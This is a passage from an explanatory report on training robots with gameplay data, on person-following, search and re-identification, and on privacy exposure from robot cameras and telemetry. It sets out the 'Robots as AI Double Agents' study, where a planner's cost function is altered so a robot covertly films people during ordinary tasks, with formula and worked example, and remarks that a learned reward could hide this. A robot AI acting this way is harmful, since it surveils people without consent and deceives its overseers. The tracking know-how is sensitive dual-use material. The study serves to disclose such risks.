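That tenth of a second makes the problem much easier. If the scene slides to the left, the player has just turned right. A policy has to guess whether the player is about to turn, which depends on what the player wants. When Choi and colleagues removed the future images, the correlation between inferred and actual sideways mouse movements fell from 0.80 to 0.11, and accuracy on key presses fell from 73% to 39%. The model can't play a game live in this form because it needs images that don't exist yet, but it can label recorded videos.

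Training it cost about $800 in computing, and the team used it to label 1,055 hours of YouTube videos from 20 games. The labels contain many errors. In Battlefield 6, a shooter that was absent from its training data, the model got 48% of key presses right, or 53% after seeing a short example of labelled play. (The text of the paper gives 63%, but the detailed results contain no figure above 59% for this model.)

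### What the labelled play did for a robot

Choi and colleagues then trained InternVL3-1B, a small model that processes images and text, to predict players' actions. They trained one version on 259 hours of recorded human play and another on that play plus the YouTube videos, about 1,300 hours in all. They fine-tuned both on robot demonstrations and compared them with a copy of InternVL3-1B that had not been trained on the game data.

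| Test | No gameplay | Recorded play only | Recorded play and YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, simulated arm | 84.8% | 96.6% | 92.2% |
| Meta-World, simulated arm | 19.9% | 25.0% | 24.8% |
| CANVAS, simulated navigation | 75.3% | 75.3% | 83.3% |
| SO101, physical arm | 70% | 80% | 80% |

In LIBERO, a robot arm moves household objects. In CANVAS, a robot navigates places such as an office, an orchard and a street, following instructions that are sometimes misleading.

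The summary of *D2E* lists the 1,300 hours alongside success rates of 96.6% on LIBERO and 83.3% on CANVAS, without making clear that the two scores come from different models. The model that scored 96.6% never saw the YouTube videos, and adding them lowered the LIBERO score. On CANVAS, recorded play alone brought no improvement, and the whole gain appeared with the YouTube videos. Choi and colleagues suggest that handling objects requires precise examples, while navigation benefits from variety. This explanation is plausible but fitted to a handful of results.

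Only the SO101 test used a physical robot, an arm that had to pick up a blue cube from one of five positions and put it in a white box. The team collected 208 demonstrations for fine-tuning and gave each model 30 attempts. The model trained without gameplay succeeded 21 times, and the two trained with it succeeded 24 times each. Three extra successes could easily be luck, so this test isn't enough to support the team's conclusion that skills from games transfer effectively to physical tasks. The simulated gains are more convincing, especially on LIBERO's long tasks, where success rose from 54.2% to 93.6%.

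### Mixed results on a stronger model

InternVL3-1B had no robot training before this experiment, so almost any practice at choosing actions might have helped it. In *Game-Enhanced Embodied Learning with Event and Foresight Pretraining*, Shan, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead started from InternVLA-A1.5, a model designed for robots. They used 223 hours of the human recordings from *D2E*, covering 20 games, and left out the YouTube videos.

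Shan and colleagues trained their model to predict the player's key presses and mouse movements over the next second. It also learned to predict how the scene would look during that second. They withheld the player's upcoming actions from the scene prediction, because the model would otherwise have relied on information that a robot doesn't have when it acts. They then fine-tuned the model on LIBERO's robot demonstrations and did the same with a copy that had not been trained on games.

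The copy succeeded in 1,718 of 2,000 simulated attempts (85.90%) and the game-trained version in 1,811 (90.55%). The effect varied widely between tasks. The game-trained version did better on 24 of the 40 tasks, worse on 10 and the same on six. When the arm had to put two mugs on their plates, successes rose from 14 to 30 out of 50. When it had to put alphabet soup and tomato sauce in a basket, they fell from 42 to 24.

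Shan and colleagues' gains were also concentrated in different tasks from those in *D2E*, which reported by far its largest improvement on LIBERO's long tasks. Shan and colleagues gained only 2.4 percentage points on those tasks, although their model had plenty of room to improve, and most of its extra successes came from two groups of shorter tasks. If gameplay taught one general skill, the same kinds of task should probably have benefited in both studies. But the two models differ in many ways, so this is only a hint that it didn't.

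A bigger problem is that the game-trained version received 12,400 more training updates than its copy. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the games from the effect of extra training. The comparison in *D2E* has the same weakness. Shan and colleagues used no physical robot.

### A game designed to teach robots

The strongest physical result comes from an unusual game. In *From Gameplay to Policy*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a virtual-reality cooking game in which players use their bare hands to move ingredients, pour and ladle. The headset tracks 26 joints in each hand, and the software records these 30 times a second, along with the position of every relevant object. The game checks whether each step of a recipe is complete, so it also labels successful attempts automatically.

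In most commercial games, the player presses a key and the object jumps into the character's hand. A recording of that shows which object the player wanted and when, but not where to hold it. The cooking game does record where the player holds the object.

A robot gripper can't copy a human hand joint by joint, so instead of transferring the hand's movements, Li and colleagues used ten hours of play to extract the point where the hand grasped each object and where the hand went next. They trained a network to predict both from a single image, varying the lighting and backgrounds as in domain randomisation. They then gave these predictions to the robot's policy as an extra input, a method they call Game2Policy.

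They tested it on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot with a simple gripper. For each of three tasks, a person operating the robot remotely demonstrated the task ten times, and the robot then attempted it 20 times.

| Task on the physical robot | Demonstrations only | Same design, no gameplay | Game2Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 10 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Pouring | 8 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
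| Using a tool | 12 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Total | 30 of 60 | 28 of 60 | 41 of 60 |

Game2Policy adds a network to the robot's policy, but the policy's larger size probably doesn't explain the improvement. When Li and colleagues added the network without training it on gameplay, the robot did no better than before (middle column). The ten hours of gameplay therefore helped, but this experiment can't show whether ten hours of video of real hands in a real kitchen would have helped as much. Sixty attempts are also few, though the gain of 11 successes is less likely to be luck than the SO101 arm's gain of three.

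In simulation, the team also varied the number of robot demonstrations. Game training raised average success by 10.0 percentage points with five demonstrations per task, but by only 4.3 points with 50. This suggests that more robot demonstrations could provide much of the same benefit as game training.

### General Intuition's unpublished evidence

The company General Intuition is betting on ordinary gameplay at a much larger scale, training models on clips from Medal, a sister company whose software lets players save and share moments from their games. Medal has more than 17 million monthly players and is on track to receive three billion clips a year, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *General Intuition raises $220m at $6.2bn valuation, trains AI on gameplay clips* (2026). The clips come with a record of which button the player pressed and when, according to The Robot Report's *General Intuition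 raises $320M to use video game data to train robots* (2026). The company therefore doesn't need to infer the player's actions from the video.

Pim de Witte, General Intuition's chief executive, argues that games contain information that is hard to find elsewhere. In many games, moving the mouse turns the player's view, so a recording of the mouse's movements roughly shows where the player chose to look. A camera on someone's forehead would miss their eye movements, he told GamesBeat in *General Intuition raises $320M at $2.3B valuation for AI frontier models*.

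In the same interview, de Witte said that the company had transferred its models to real robots much sooner than it expected. This is a company's claim about its own product, and GamesBeat doesn't name the robot or task or give a success rate. The company also pays people to operate robots remotely, both in simulation and in the real world, so even a convincing demonstration would not show how much of the robot's skill came from games.

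When General Intuition raised its first $134 million in October 2025, its early focus included gaming and search-and-rescue drones, according to PocketGamer.biz's *General Intuition raises $134m to train AI agents using gameplay videos* (2025). In an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Medal raises $133.7M to build general AI agents using gaming data* (2025), De Witte said the company would first measure its agents against human players inside commercial games, then move them to physical robots and rescue drones. He also considered generated worlds like Genie 3's unsafe as a basis for physical robots and preferred conventional game engines, which behave predictably.

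Rescue drones are dual-use, so General Intuition's limits on use matter. GamesBeat reports that, as a public-benefit corporation, the company promises not to develop technology that replaces game developers, designers or artists. The interview contains no limit on lethal uses or surveillance.

Takahashi (2026) reports in *General Intuition raises another $220M at $6.2B valuation for training models* that investors valued General Intuition at $6.2 billion in September 2026 and that the company was starting to make its models available. The valuation shows little beyond investors' confidence. Wider access would be more informative because customers could measure how well the models control a robot.

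### A general skill or a warm-up?

These results fit two explanations. Gameplay might teach a general skill, such as moving through a space towards a goal, that remains useful whatever body the model controls. Or, more simply, gameplay might make the start of robot training easier by giving the model practice at turning images into actions, in which case many other kinds of practice would have helped as much.

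SIMA 2 is the best evidence for a general skill, because it could find its way to things in Minecraft and on photorealistic streets without having trained on either. The navigation results in *D2E* also support this. The largest gains came when the instructions were misleading and the robot had to rely more on its own judgement. Its success rate with those instructions rose from 53% to 87% in the simulated orchard and from 40% to 73% on the pavement. But the SIMA 2 result involves no robot, and the robot in the *D2E* navigation results was simulated.

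Otherwise, game training in the robot experiments looks more like a warm-up for learning than a source of skills that carry over. Li and colleagues found that the benefit shrinks as the robot gets more demonstrations. Choi and colleagues report that their game-trained models began improving at once during robot training, while the model without gameplay made little progress at first. They take this as a sign that games give a model better-suited representations, but a good warm-up would have the same effect. The ten tasks on which Shan and colleagues' model did worse are hard to explain if it had acquired a skill that is useful everywhere.

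A fair test would give two copies of a model the same amount of extra training, one on gameplay and the other on something else, such as videos of people walking around or recordings from a robot simulator. Both copies would then control the same physical robot, first with no robot demonstrations and then with gradually more. None of the three projects ran this test. Until someone does, the warm-up explanation is the safer assumption for robots, and the evidence for a general skill comes from virtual worlds.

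A warm-up on gameplay still helps someone who wants to misuse a robot, because it reduces the number of demonstrations they must collect. It helps less if they need only a few demonstrations anyway. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, reports that one of Google DeepMind's robot models can adapt to a new two-armed body within a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. Parada says this works even for bodies with very different shapes and sensors, including the SO101, the arm for which Choi and colleagues collected 208 demonstrations of a single task. Parada credits a technique for transferring motions between robots and does not mention gameplay.

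The announcement gives no success rates for the new robot bodies, and only early-access partners can use the model. Like all the physical tests of game training described here, it concerns robot arms. Training a robot's model on Minecraft so that it picks up a cube slightly more often does not make the robot more dangerous to passers-by. Navigation is more relevant to surveillance, but the evidence that game training improves it comes entirely from simulation.

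## Which of these skills would help someone follow or search for people?

The four most useful skills are keeping a moving person in view, searching for someone described in words, moving without GPS or a map, and going to look in order to answer a question. Robots are already fairly good at following one person when nobody else is around. They do worse in crowds, and they often fail to find someone again after losing sight of them. There is less evidence from physical robots for the other three skills, and much of it comes from robots that looked for furniture or flew around a racetrack.

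### From following a monster to following a person

Active tracking moved from game software to a real robot years ago. In *End-to-end Active Object Tracking and Its Real-world Deployment via Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2018) trained a tracker to follow a monster that moved along a set path in Doom, a first-person shooter. They also used more realistic scenes built with Unreal Engine, a game engine. At each step, the policy received the screen image and chose one of six actions, such as turning left while moving forward. It learned through reinforcement, with a reward for following the target closely. Older systems used one program to find the target in the image and another to steer the camera, and engineers had to tune the two together. Luo and colleagues replaced both with a single network.

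*End-to-end Active Object Tracking via Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an earlier version of the work, mentions real-world use only as a possibility. By 2018, the team had run a simulator-trained tracker on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. The robot followed targets indoors and outdoors without further training. To achieve this, the team had varied the target's speed and path and the appearance of the scene during training.

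In *TrackVLA*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) let the operator describe the target in words, such as a "man in a black suit with a white belt". Their model is a VLA that plans the robot's next ten positions. They trained it on 855,000 simulated tracking samples and as many questions about images and videos, including 362,000 about recognising people. When shown two strangers and given a description of one, the model headed for the right person 80.7% of the time, compared with 62.3% for a version trained without the questions and 50% for guessing.

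Wang and colleagues also built EVT-Bench, the person-following benchmark described earlier, which has three levels with 1,405 test runs each. At the easiest level, the robot is only told to follow "the person". At the middle level, other people cross the target's path and the robot gets a detailed description of the target. At the hardest level, the other people look identical to the target and the instruction is deliberately vague, such as to follow the first person the robot sees. A description can't distinguish the target from the others at this level, so the robot has to remember which person it started following.

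The virtual people walk towards preset destinations at a natural speed of 1.0 to 1.5 metres per second. They avoid collisions but don't try to evade the robot. Success depends only on where the robot is at the end of the run, so a robot that loses the person and finds them again can still pass.

Several teams have since tried to do better. *TrackVLA++* (2025) describes a successor to TrackVLA with a longer memory and up to four cameras. *ReferTrack* (Ye, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on picking out the right person, and *CST-WM* (Hu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) on finding the person again after losing sight of them. Zhang, Yao and colleagues used the benchmark to test the follower described earlier, which predicts several routes. *ReferTrack* also lists scores for CoMaTrack, a tracker trained against opponents that adapted to it.

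| System | Cameras | One person | Others nearby | Identical people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrackVLA, May 2025 | 1 | 85.1% | 57.6% | 50.2% |
| TrackVLA++, October 2025 | 1 | 86.0% | 66.5% | 51.2% |
| TrackVLA++, October 2025 | 4 | 90.9% | 74.0% | 55.9% |
| CoMaTrack, March 2026 | 3 or 4 | 92.1% | 74.2% | 57.5% |
| ReferTrack, July 2026 | 1 | 89.4% | 73.3% | 74.1% |
| CST-WM, September 2026 | 1 | 88.7% | not tested | not tested |
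| Zhang, Yao and colleagues, November 2026 | 1 | 87.9% | 41.2% | 55.4% |

Following one person was nearly as reliable in May 2025 as it is now. Most of the progress since then has been in following someone in a crowd. Small differences in the table mean little, because these scores can be hard to reproduce. When Zhang, Yao and colleagues tested OpenTrackVLA, an open-source tracker, it succeeded in 47.2% of the single-person runs, while its developers had reported 64.8%.

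Training a model to do basic following now also takes little computing power. Wang and colleagues used 24 data-centre processors for about 15 hours. Zhang, Yao and colleagues used two consumer graphics cards for about five hours and got a slightly better single-person score. But their small model did much worse when other people were nearby, colliding with the person it was following in 17.4% of those runs.

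### Why crowds are difficult

A robot in a crowd can fail because it picks the wrong person or because it steers badly. Ye and colleagues designed an experiment that separates these failures. In their system, a detector draws a numbered box around every pedestrian in the camera image. The model then chooses the number of the person who fits the description, or answers that the person isn't there, before planning a route.

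With other people nearby, the system succeeded in 73.3% of runs. When the team told it which box marked the correct person, success rose to 81.5%. The scripted controller that produced the training examples knew everyone's exact position in the simulator and succeeded in 85.1% of runs. Picking the wrong person lowered success by about eight percentage points, and imperfect steering lowered it by about four. Since even a controller with full information failed in about 15% of runs, this method can reach about 85% at most.

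Recognition can improve without any work on robots. This matters for misuse because a better model for recognising people in photographs could also make a robot better at following them. Ye and colleagues point out that large collections of labelled pictures, including street scenes filmed from cars, could help train the recognition part of a tracker.

### Losing sight of the target

People walk behind vans and turn corners, and a tracker that updates its idea of the target at the wrong moment may start following someone else. The system in *TrackVLA++* guards against this with a stored description of the target's appearance, which it updates at each step:

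```
M_new = (1 − w) · M_old + w · f
w     = C / (C_avg + C)
```

*M* is the stored appearance, and *f* is the current appearance of the person the model identifies as the target. *C* is the model's confidence in that identification, from 0 to 1, and *C_avg* is its average confidence so far. When *C* equals *C_avg*, *w* is one half, and the new memory is an equal mix of *M* and *f*. If the model classifies the target as hidden, it sets *C* to zero. Then *w* is also zero and the memory doesn't change, so a passer-by can't overwrite it.

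To find someone it has lost sight of, a robot needs to know where to look as well as what the person looks like. Hu and colleagues' robot uses a world model to predict what it would see after different sequences of movements, then chooses a sequence that should bring the person back into view. In simulation, it found the person again in 84% of cases after a short obstruction and 69% after a long one. The rate was 73% when the person had drifted out of the frame and 65% when someone else had crossed in front.

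Each of these figures is for losing sight of the target once, but this happens many times during a walk through a town. If a tracker recovers its target after each loss with independent probability *p*, the probability that it recovers the target after all of ten losses is *p*^10.

| Chance of recovering after one loss | Chance of surviving ten losses |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 84% | 17% |
| 90% | 35% |
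| 99% | 90% |

An improvement from 90% to 99% sounds modest, but it turns a tracker that usually loses its target into one that usually doesn't.

The assumption of independence is unrealistic. Someone in a bright yellow coat on an empty street is easier to find every time than someone in a dark coat at a railway station. Suppose half of all walks are easy, with *p* = 1, and half are hard, with *p* = 0.8. The average is still 0.9, but the tracker now recovers from all ten losses on 55% of walks instead of 35%. The simple formula can therefore underestimate how often a tracker succeeds overall, and it doesn't show that some people are much easier to follow than others.

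### Following on real robots

Wang and colleagues tested TrackVLA on a Unitree Go2 robot dog and compared it with the DJI Flip, a consumer drone with its own tracking function. Both kept up with a person in the open in all ten attempts. The robot dog succeeded nine times among walls and other obstructions and seven times with a fast-moving target, compared with seven and five for the drone. These differences could be luck, and the two machines face different obstacles. The drone's result matters more for surveillance, because it shows that anyone can buy a machine that follows a person across open ground.

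Hu and colleagues ran a harder test in a library, office corridors and a car park at night. A trial failed if the robot hit something, followed the wrong person or lost the target for more than 6.8 seconds. Their system succeeded in 20 of 30 trials and TrackVLA in 14. Their system did better in trials with obstructions (eight successes to four) and fast walking (six to four). When a second person in similar clothing crossed the robot's path, both systems succeeded in six of ten trials. Hu and colleagues' system probably did no better than TrackVLA there because it has no memory of the target's identity.

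Planning ahead also takes time. Choosing one movement took 267 seconds with the settings Hu and colleagues used for their main simulated results, and the simulation paused during that time. On the real robot, they cut the planning to four steps ahead, and the robot made one decision every 1.4 seconds. A person walking at 1.5 metres per second covers about two metres in that time.

TrackVLA succeeded in 26 of 30 trials when its own developers tested it and in 14 of 30 when Hu and colleagues did. Overall, a robot dog seems able to follow one person to the end of a physical test course roughly half to nine-tenths of the time, depending on the course. *TrackVLA++* reports improvements over TrackVLA of 14% with obstacles, 7% on winding paths and 17% with a distracting person. Ye and colleagues ran their system on a robot dog and a humanoid but give no success rates.

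These teams intend their work for civilian companion, guide and service robots. Neither *TrackVLA* nor *TrackVLA++* discusses misuse, although Wang and colleagues include pursuit and evasion among their real-world demonstrations. Their limitations section covers the camera's narrow view and the robot's simple movement controller, while Hu and colleagues list detector errors, the lack of memory for identity and the planning time. Leaving out misuse fits Righetti and Boulanin's complaint that roboticists have no incentive to assess such risks before they share their software.

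### Searching for someone described in words

A search agent has to decide where to look and then recognise the right person. Rescue teams want these skills for finding missing people, and an abuser could use them to find someone in hiding.

The trackers avoid most of this problem because every EVT-Bench run starts with the robot near its target and facing roughly towards them. The trackers are also poor at searching once someone has been gone for a while. If none of the futures that Hu and colleagues' robot predicts brings the person back into view, it makes a safe move and tries again, with no record of where it has already looked. Ye and colleagues' system can at least report that the described person isn't in view instead of selecting the nearest stranger, and a searcher needs that ability.

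The best physical evidence for indoor search is still the wheeled robot described earlier, which found a named type of object in 90% of attempts in six unfamiliar homes. That rate is probably too optimistic for people. A person can move into a room the robot has already searched, and the robot must reject everyone who doesn't fit the description, whereas a robot looking for a couch can accept any couch. The system in *TrackVLA++* had only two described strangers to choose between and chose correctly in 87.5% of cases.

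Outdoors, AI-controlled drones fall well short of human pilots. Even the best model in Park and colleagues' real flights reached a moving target only half the time, although the targets in the matching simulated tasks moved far more slowly than a person walks. A competent pilot should hardly ever lose something that slow. Other AI-controlled drones have beaten champion pilots on racetracks, so the flying itself is good enough, and the weakness must be in interpreting the scene and deciding where to go. The autonomous flights over Učka mountain covered real wilderness, but their task was to detect people, which is easier than finding one particular person in a busy district.

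### Moving without GPS or a map

GPS works poorly inside buildings and doesn't show where the walls are. A robot that navigates by camera could search a damaged building for survivors. It could also follow someone indoors or look around private rooms that its operator has never seen. Righetti and Boulanin think it is easy to foresee that open-source software for navigating by camera could be used for drone surveillance.

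Following requires less of this ability than searching does. The person in front has already chosen a route that someone can walk, and the robot only needs that person's position relative to itself. Hu and colleagues' planner used neither a map nor depth measurements. This makes it less safe, because its safety check limits how far the robot moves in one step without measuring the distance to any obstacle. Wang and colleagues' robot dog had a laser scanner for avoiding obstacles.

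A searching robot must keep track of where it has been and reach places outside its current view. The test in the six homes is the most relevant physical result because the robot built its own map as it went. The racing drones were far faster, but they relied on a map of the track.

Another approach is to give the robot a photograph of its destination, which is how Zhang, Gao and Xu use their navigation world model. The model predicts what the robot would see after each of several sequences of movements, and software picks the sequence whose predicted view best matches the photograph. They score this mainly by how far the planned path deviates from a recorded one, which doesn't measure how often a robot reaches the destination.

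In a separate test on following written directions through buildings, they report "oracle success". By the usual definition, this counts a run as successful if the agent came near the goal at any point, even if it then kept going. That would be a failure for a delivery robot, but it might be enough for a robot that only had to photograph a doorway.

### Going to look in order to answer a question

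A robot could also go and find the answer to a question, a task researchers call embodied question answering. It has to work out where the answer might be, get there, decide when it has seen enough and reply in words. A relative might ask whether someone who lives alone is up and about, but a stalker might also ask whether a former partner is at home. Neither has to watch any video, which makes it easier to ask often.

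SIMA 2 can combine finding things with answering in words, but only in virtual worlds. TrackVLA can follow a person or answer questions about video, depending on a marker in its input. Wang and colleagues tested these abilities separately, so their results don't measure how often a physical robot would go to the right place and return with a correct answer. This remains the least proven of the four skills on real machines.

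### Following someone without knowing who they are

None of these trackers needs the target's name, because a description such as "the person in red" is enough as long as only one person is wearing red. Their task is close to re-identification, which means recognising that two images show the same person, usually from clothing and build. Ye and colleagues built their recognition training from a re-identification dataset, and they suggest that a dedicated re-identification program could pick out the target for their robot.

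Face recognition and gait recognition, which compares how people walk, are separate components. They compare a person with stored records and can supply a name if the record has one. Laws on biometric identification target this step.

If a robot that follows people could also identify them, its operator could supply a name or an old photograph instead of describing the clothes someone is wearing that day. The robot could recognise the same person the next day in a different coat, and its log would become a history of a named person's movements. Identification could also help the robot tell apart people who dress alike. But a robot that follows from behind mostly sees the back of someone's head, so face recognition would often not work during the pursuit.

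Leaving out identification gives people limited protection. A robot that follows a stranger home reveals their address, which often leads to a name. The man in South Tyrol already knew whom he was watching, as many stalkers do, so face recognition would help him little. It would be much more useful to an organisation that wanted to know who had attended a demonstration.

### One operator, many machines

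A person flying a drone by hand can follow only one target, and only while they are at the controls, which limits how many people anyone can watch. A robot that follows by itself removes that limit because it needs an operator only when something goes wrong.

How many robots one person can manage also depends on *p*. Suppose each robot loses sight of its target ten times an hour, and the operator spends six minutes helping each time it fails to recover. At *p* = 0.9, each robot fails about once an hour, so one operator could manage at most ten robots. The maximum rises to 100 at *p* = 0.99, and is six at *p* = 0.84, the best rate in Hu and colleagues' simulations. The number of losses and the six minutes are invented, and the calculation ignores flat batteries and robots that need help at the same moment. But it shows that a small gain in reliability can greatly increase the number of people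 one operator can track.

Hardware and connections also limit these systems. Wang and colleagues' robot dog sent its camera images over the internet to a server with a high-end graphics card, and Ye and colleagues' robots also depended on a remote server. Park and colleagues had wireless interference with their small drones. An operator with many robots would therefore save on pilots but pay for machines, computing and reliable connections. Rescue services face the same trade-off when one commander oversees several drones over a river, as would a police force that wanted to fly more drones without hiring more pilots.

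## How can robots and simulators expose people who never agreed to be recorded?

A robot that navigates by camera films whoever is in front of it, and its maker may keep the footage, show it to staff and train new models on it. In July 2026, a company began sending humanoid robots into San Francisco homes on those terms. The customer who books such a robot has agreed to some terms, but guests, flatmates and passers-by usually haven't. Some people are also exposed before any robot is deployed, because many of the simulated homes in which robots train are copies of real ones.

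### Real homes in the simulator

To copy a home into a simulator, someone scans every room with a camera that records both colour and distance. Software works out where the camera was for each picture and combines the distances into a cloud of points. It then joins the points into a continuous surface and covers it with the photographs. Annotators mark which parts are floor, wall or chair. The simulator can then compute what an agent would see from any position and stop it from moving through furniture.

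A robot learning to find a chair needs only the walls and furniture, but the photographs also show whatever the residents left out that day, such as family portraits, letters, medicine bottles or a child's name on a bedroom door. An editor can blur a face or a name, but blurring the floor plan would ruin the scene, and the floor plan shows where the doors are and where people sleep.

Two widely used collections, Matterport3D (2017) and Habitat-Matterport 3D (2021), contain scans of 90 and 1,000 buildings, many of them homes. The Matterport3D paper thanks the photographers who agreed to share their scans, but their agreement doesn't show that a lodger or a relative pictured in a hallway portrait also agreed. Facebook went further with Replica, a 2019 set of 18 indoor scenes, and said it had removed personal details such as family photographs. Outdoor scans can come from the public, including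 Pokémon Go players who filmed local landmarks.

Scanned scenes of homes expose belongings more than people, because scans work best in empty rooms and the people a simulated robot follows are usually avatars that developers add later. A scan also shows a home on a single day, while a household robot may record the same rooms, and the people in them, every week.

### Routes chosen for what the camera sees

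A working robot's route affects whom it records. Shome, Kingston and Kavraki (2023), in *Robots as AI Double Agents*, showed that whoever sets up a robot can make it film people while it does its ordinary job. They changed the motion planner, the software that finds a path to the goal without collisions. A planner normally picks the shortest path. Theirs counted some parts of the path as longer or shorter than they were, depending on whether a person was in view:

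```
ordinary:             cost = Σ d
film people more:     cost = Σ d / k  (person in view)  +  Σ k · d  (nobody in view)
film people less:     cost = Σ k · d  (person in view)  +  Σ d / k  (nobody in view)
```

Here *d* is the length of a small piece of the path, Σ adds up the pieces, and *k* is a number above 1 that sets how much filming matters compared with distance. The planner still picks the path with the lowest total.

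Suppose a robot has to carry a box across a workshop where one person is working, and *k* is 2. The three routes and their lengths are invented.

| Route | Length | Person in view for | Ordinary cost | Cost to film more | Cost to film less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across | 10 m | 2 m | **10** | 17 | 8 |
| Past the workbench | 13 m | 10 m | 13 | **11** | 21.5 |
| Behind the shelves | 12 m | 0 m | 12 | 24 | **6** |

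An ordinary planner sends the robot straight across. A planner set to film more sends it on a three-metre detour past the workbench, because it counts the ten metres with the person in view as only five. The robot delivers the box either way. In the actual method, a path also includes the robot's joint movements, so the robot can film someone by turning its camera as well as by driving somewhere else.

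Shome and colleagues tested this on a simulated Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm. In two scenarios, the robot had a camera on its wrist and moved its arm near one or three people. In another, it had a camera on its head and drove among nine people. The camera could see two metres ahead, and the software counted a person as filmed when the camera's field of view touched a sphere around their head. The team ran each setting 100 times with random starting points and goals.

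With *k* at 2, the robot had someone in view for more than 58% of its path on average in every scenario, and its paths were less than 1.4 times as long as usual. Higher values of *k* produced more filming but much longer paths. When the team reversed the weights, filming fell below 0.25% of the path. Even the ordinary planner had someone in view for about a quarter of the path in the scenario with three people, though no one intended it.

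Shome and colleagues call the loss of performance small. A path a third longer would cost a warehouse money, so its owner might well notice. But the owner may have chosen the setting, and a worker at the bench would see only a robot carrying a box. The experiment was limited because the simulated people stood still, the planner knew in advance where their heads were, and the team did not measure whether the images were good enough to recognise anyone. It shows how easily someone could redirect a robot's camera, since open-source planning software already accepts custom cost functions, but it isn't evidence that anyone has done so.

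The same idea should work for a delivery robot with a learned policy if its developer adds a reward for keeping faces in view. That would be harder to discover than a term in a planner's cost function, which an inspector can read, because the learned behavior is spread across the network's parameters.

### Where the recordings go

A maker can limit exposure most simply by leaving the recordings on the robot. Matic Robots, which makes a cleaning robot, promises in its *Privacy Policy* that all processing happens on the machine and that the company collects no video or audio except during support the owner has authorised. Amazon's home robot, Astro, keeps its navigation data on the device but sends video to Amazon's cloud when the owner watches the live view or has the robot record its patrols.

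Storing a home robot's recordings locally protects a household from the manufacturer, but it does not protect the people in the household from one another. *Your robotic vacuum is a witness* (Fradella, Grispos and Joun, 2026) discusses home robots as a source of evidence and begins with a husband in Taiwan who suspected his wife of having an affair. Whoever controls the account can often view the robot's recordings, and the other people in the home may not know that.

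Owners can't always check what a robot sends to its maker. Spot, Boston Dynamics' robot dog, works without an internet connection, but the company requires owners to connect a tablet from time to time, which passes on diagnostic data. Owners can read the performance figures but not the service logs, which stay encrypted until the company's technicians examine them, according to Boston Dynamics' *Spot Privacy Notice*.

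One dispute over such data concerns the Unitree G1, the humanoid on which Li and colleagues tested their cooking-game training. For *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) intercepted ten minutes of its data on 9 September 2025 and found that the robot was sending a report to remote servers every five minutes without notifying its operator. The reports covered the robot's battery, orientation, joint torques and temperatures, and running programs.

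Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe the G1 robot as a covert surveillance device, but the reports they intercepted contained no sound or pictures. The robot does pass sound, video and 3D scans between its own components, but the team writes that their limited inspection could not confirm that any of this left the robot. The reports, at 4.6 kilobytes every five minutes, are thousands of times too small to explain the traffic they measured going to the main server, about one megabit per second. That rate is enough for compressed video. They call the traffic sensor data, but the reports are the only contents they show.

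*Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, from CIIRC, a research institute at the Czech Technical University, is more cautious, which seems right. The direct evidence comes mainly from two studies by the security company Alias Robotics, and nobody has repeated them widely on other versions of the robot's software. CIIRC also warns against dismissing the data that did leave the robot, because months of joint and movement records can reveal people's routines and a building's layout.

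Even an honest maker can't guarantee who will see a robot's recordings, because outsiders have taken control of commercial robots, as IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* describes. On 29 September 2025, Unitree responded to reports of security and network problems. It said it had fixed most of them and would soon send out the updates, according to Deep News' *Unitree Technology Responds to Robot Security Vulnerabilities* (2025).

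### Remote operators and training data

Workers see some recordings because they must label what the recordings show before a model can learn from them. In 2020, test versions of iRobot's vacuum cleaners filmed homes, and the company sent the images to contractors abroad for labelling. At least 15 sensitive images ended up in contractors' Facebook groups, including pictures of young children and of a woman on the toilet, according to Reviewed's *Is my robot vac spying on me?*, which draws on 2022 reporting by MIT Technology Review. iRobot replied that its agreement with the testers covered the use of their data. Some testers felt they had not agreed to this, although the machines carried labels saying they were recording video.

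Ecovacs, another maker of robot vacuums, trains its AI on data from customers who have joined a product improvement programme. Schneier's *Deebot Robot Vacuums Are Using Photos and Audio to Train Their AI* quotes the company as saying that it anonymises the data on the machine before uploading it. CHOICE's *What your robot vacuum knows about you* reports that when the software can't recognise an object and the customer has given permission, staff at affiliated companies in China look at the image. Ecovacs promises in its privacy policy to blur any area where the software detects a human body. The blurring is least reliable on the images that staff review, because software that can't recognise an object may also miss a person.

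The business of Tau Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, depends on filming. In late July 2026, it began renting out humanoid cleaning robots for $30 an hour, according to KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city* (2026). CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* (2026) describes a pilot programme open to 1,000 households. A remote operator controls the robot together with an AI system and watches live video from cameras on its head and both wrists.

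Tau's customers can't turn off the recording. The company trains its models on the footage without blurring faces and keeps it indefinitely unless the customer asks Tau to delete it. KTVU reports that supervisors and support staff can view the footage if something goes wrong, and that Tau's engineers and outside data processors also have access. Tau also saves 3D data about the rooms and uses contractors to label its recordings, according to Antipov (2026) in *Самый дешевый андроид-уборщик в мире. Стартап моет квартиры ради тренировки моделей*. A cleaning visit can therefore yield much the same material as a home scan, along with footage of the residents.

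Tau is unusually frank about this and sets some limits. It says that it doesn't sell personal information, that the microphones are off, and that the robot stays out of bedrooms and bathrooms unless the customer asks it to clean them. It promises never to use face recognition or to match faces between visits. But it admits that it can't remove a visit's influence from a model it has already trained. The Gadgeteer (2026) points out that Tau's terms give it a permanent licence to the footage, which continues after a customer closes their account.

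People have to trust Tau to keep its promise about face recognition, because the faces remain in the files. A new owner, a change of policy or a theft could undo that protection. Few people are affected for now, since Tau had completed only a couple of hundred cleanings by November, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026).

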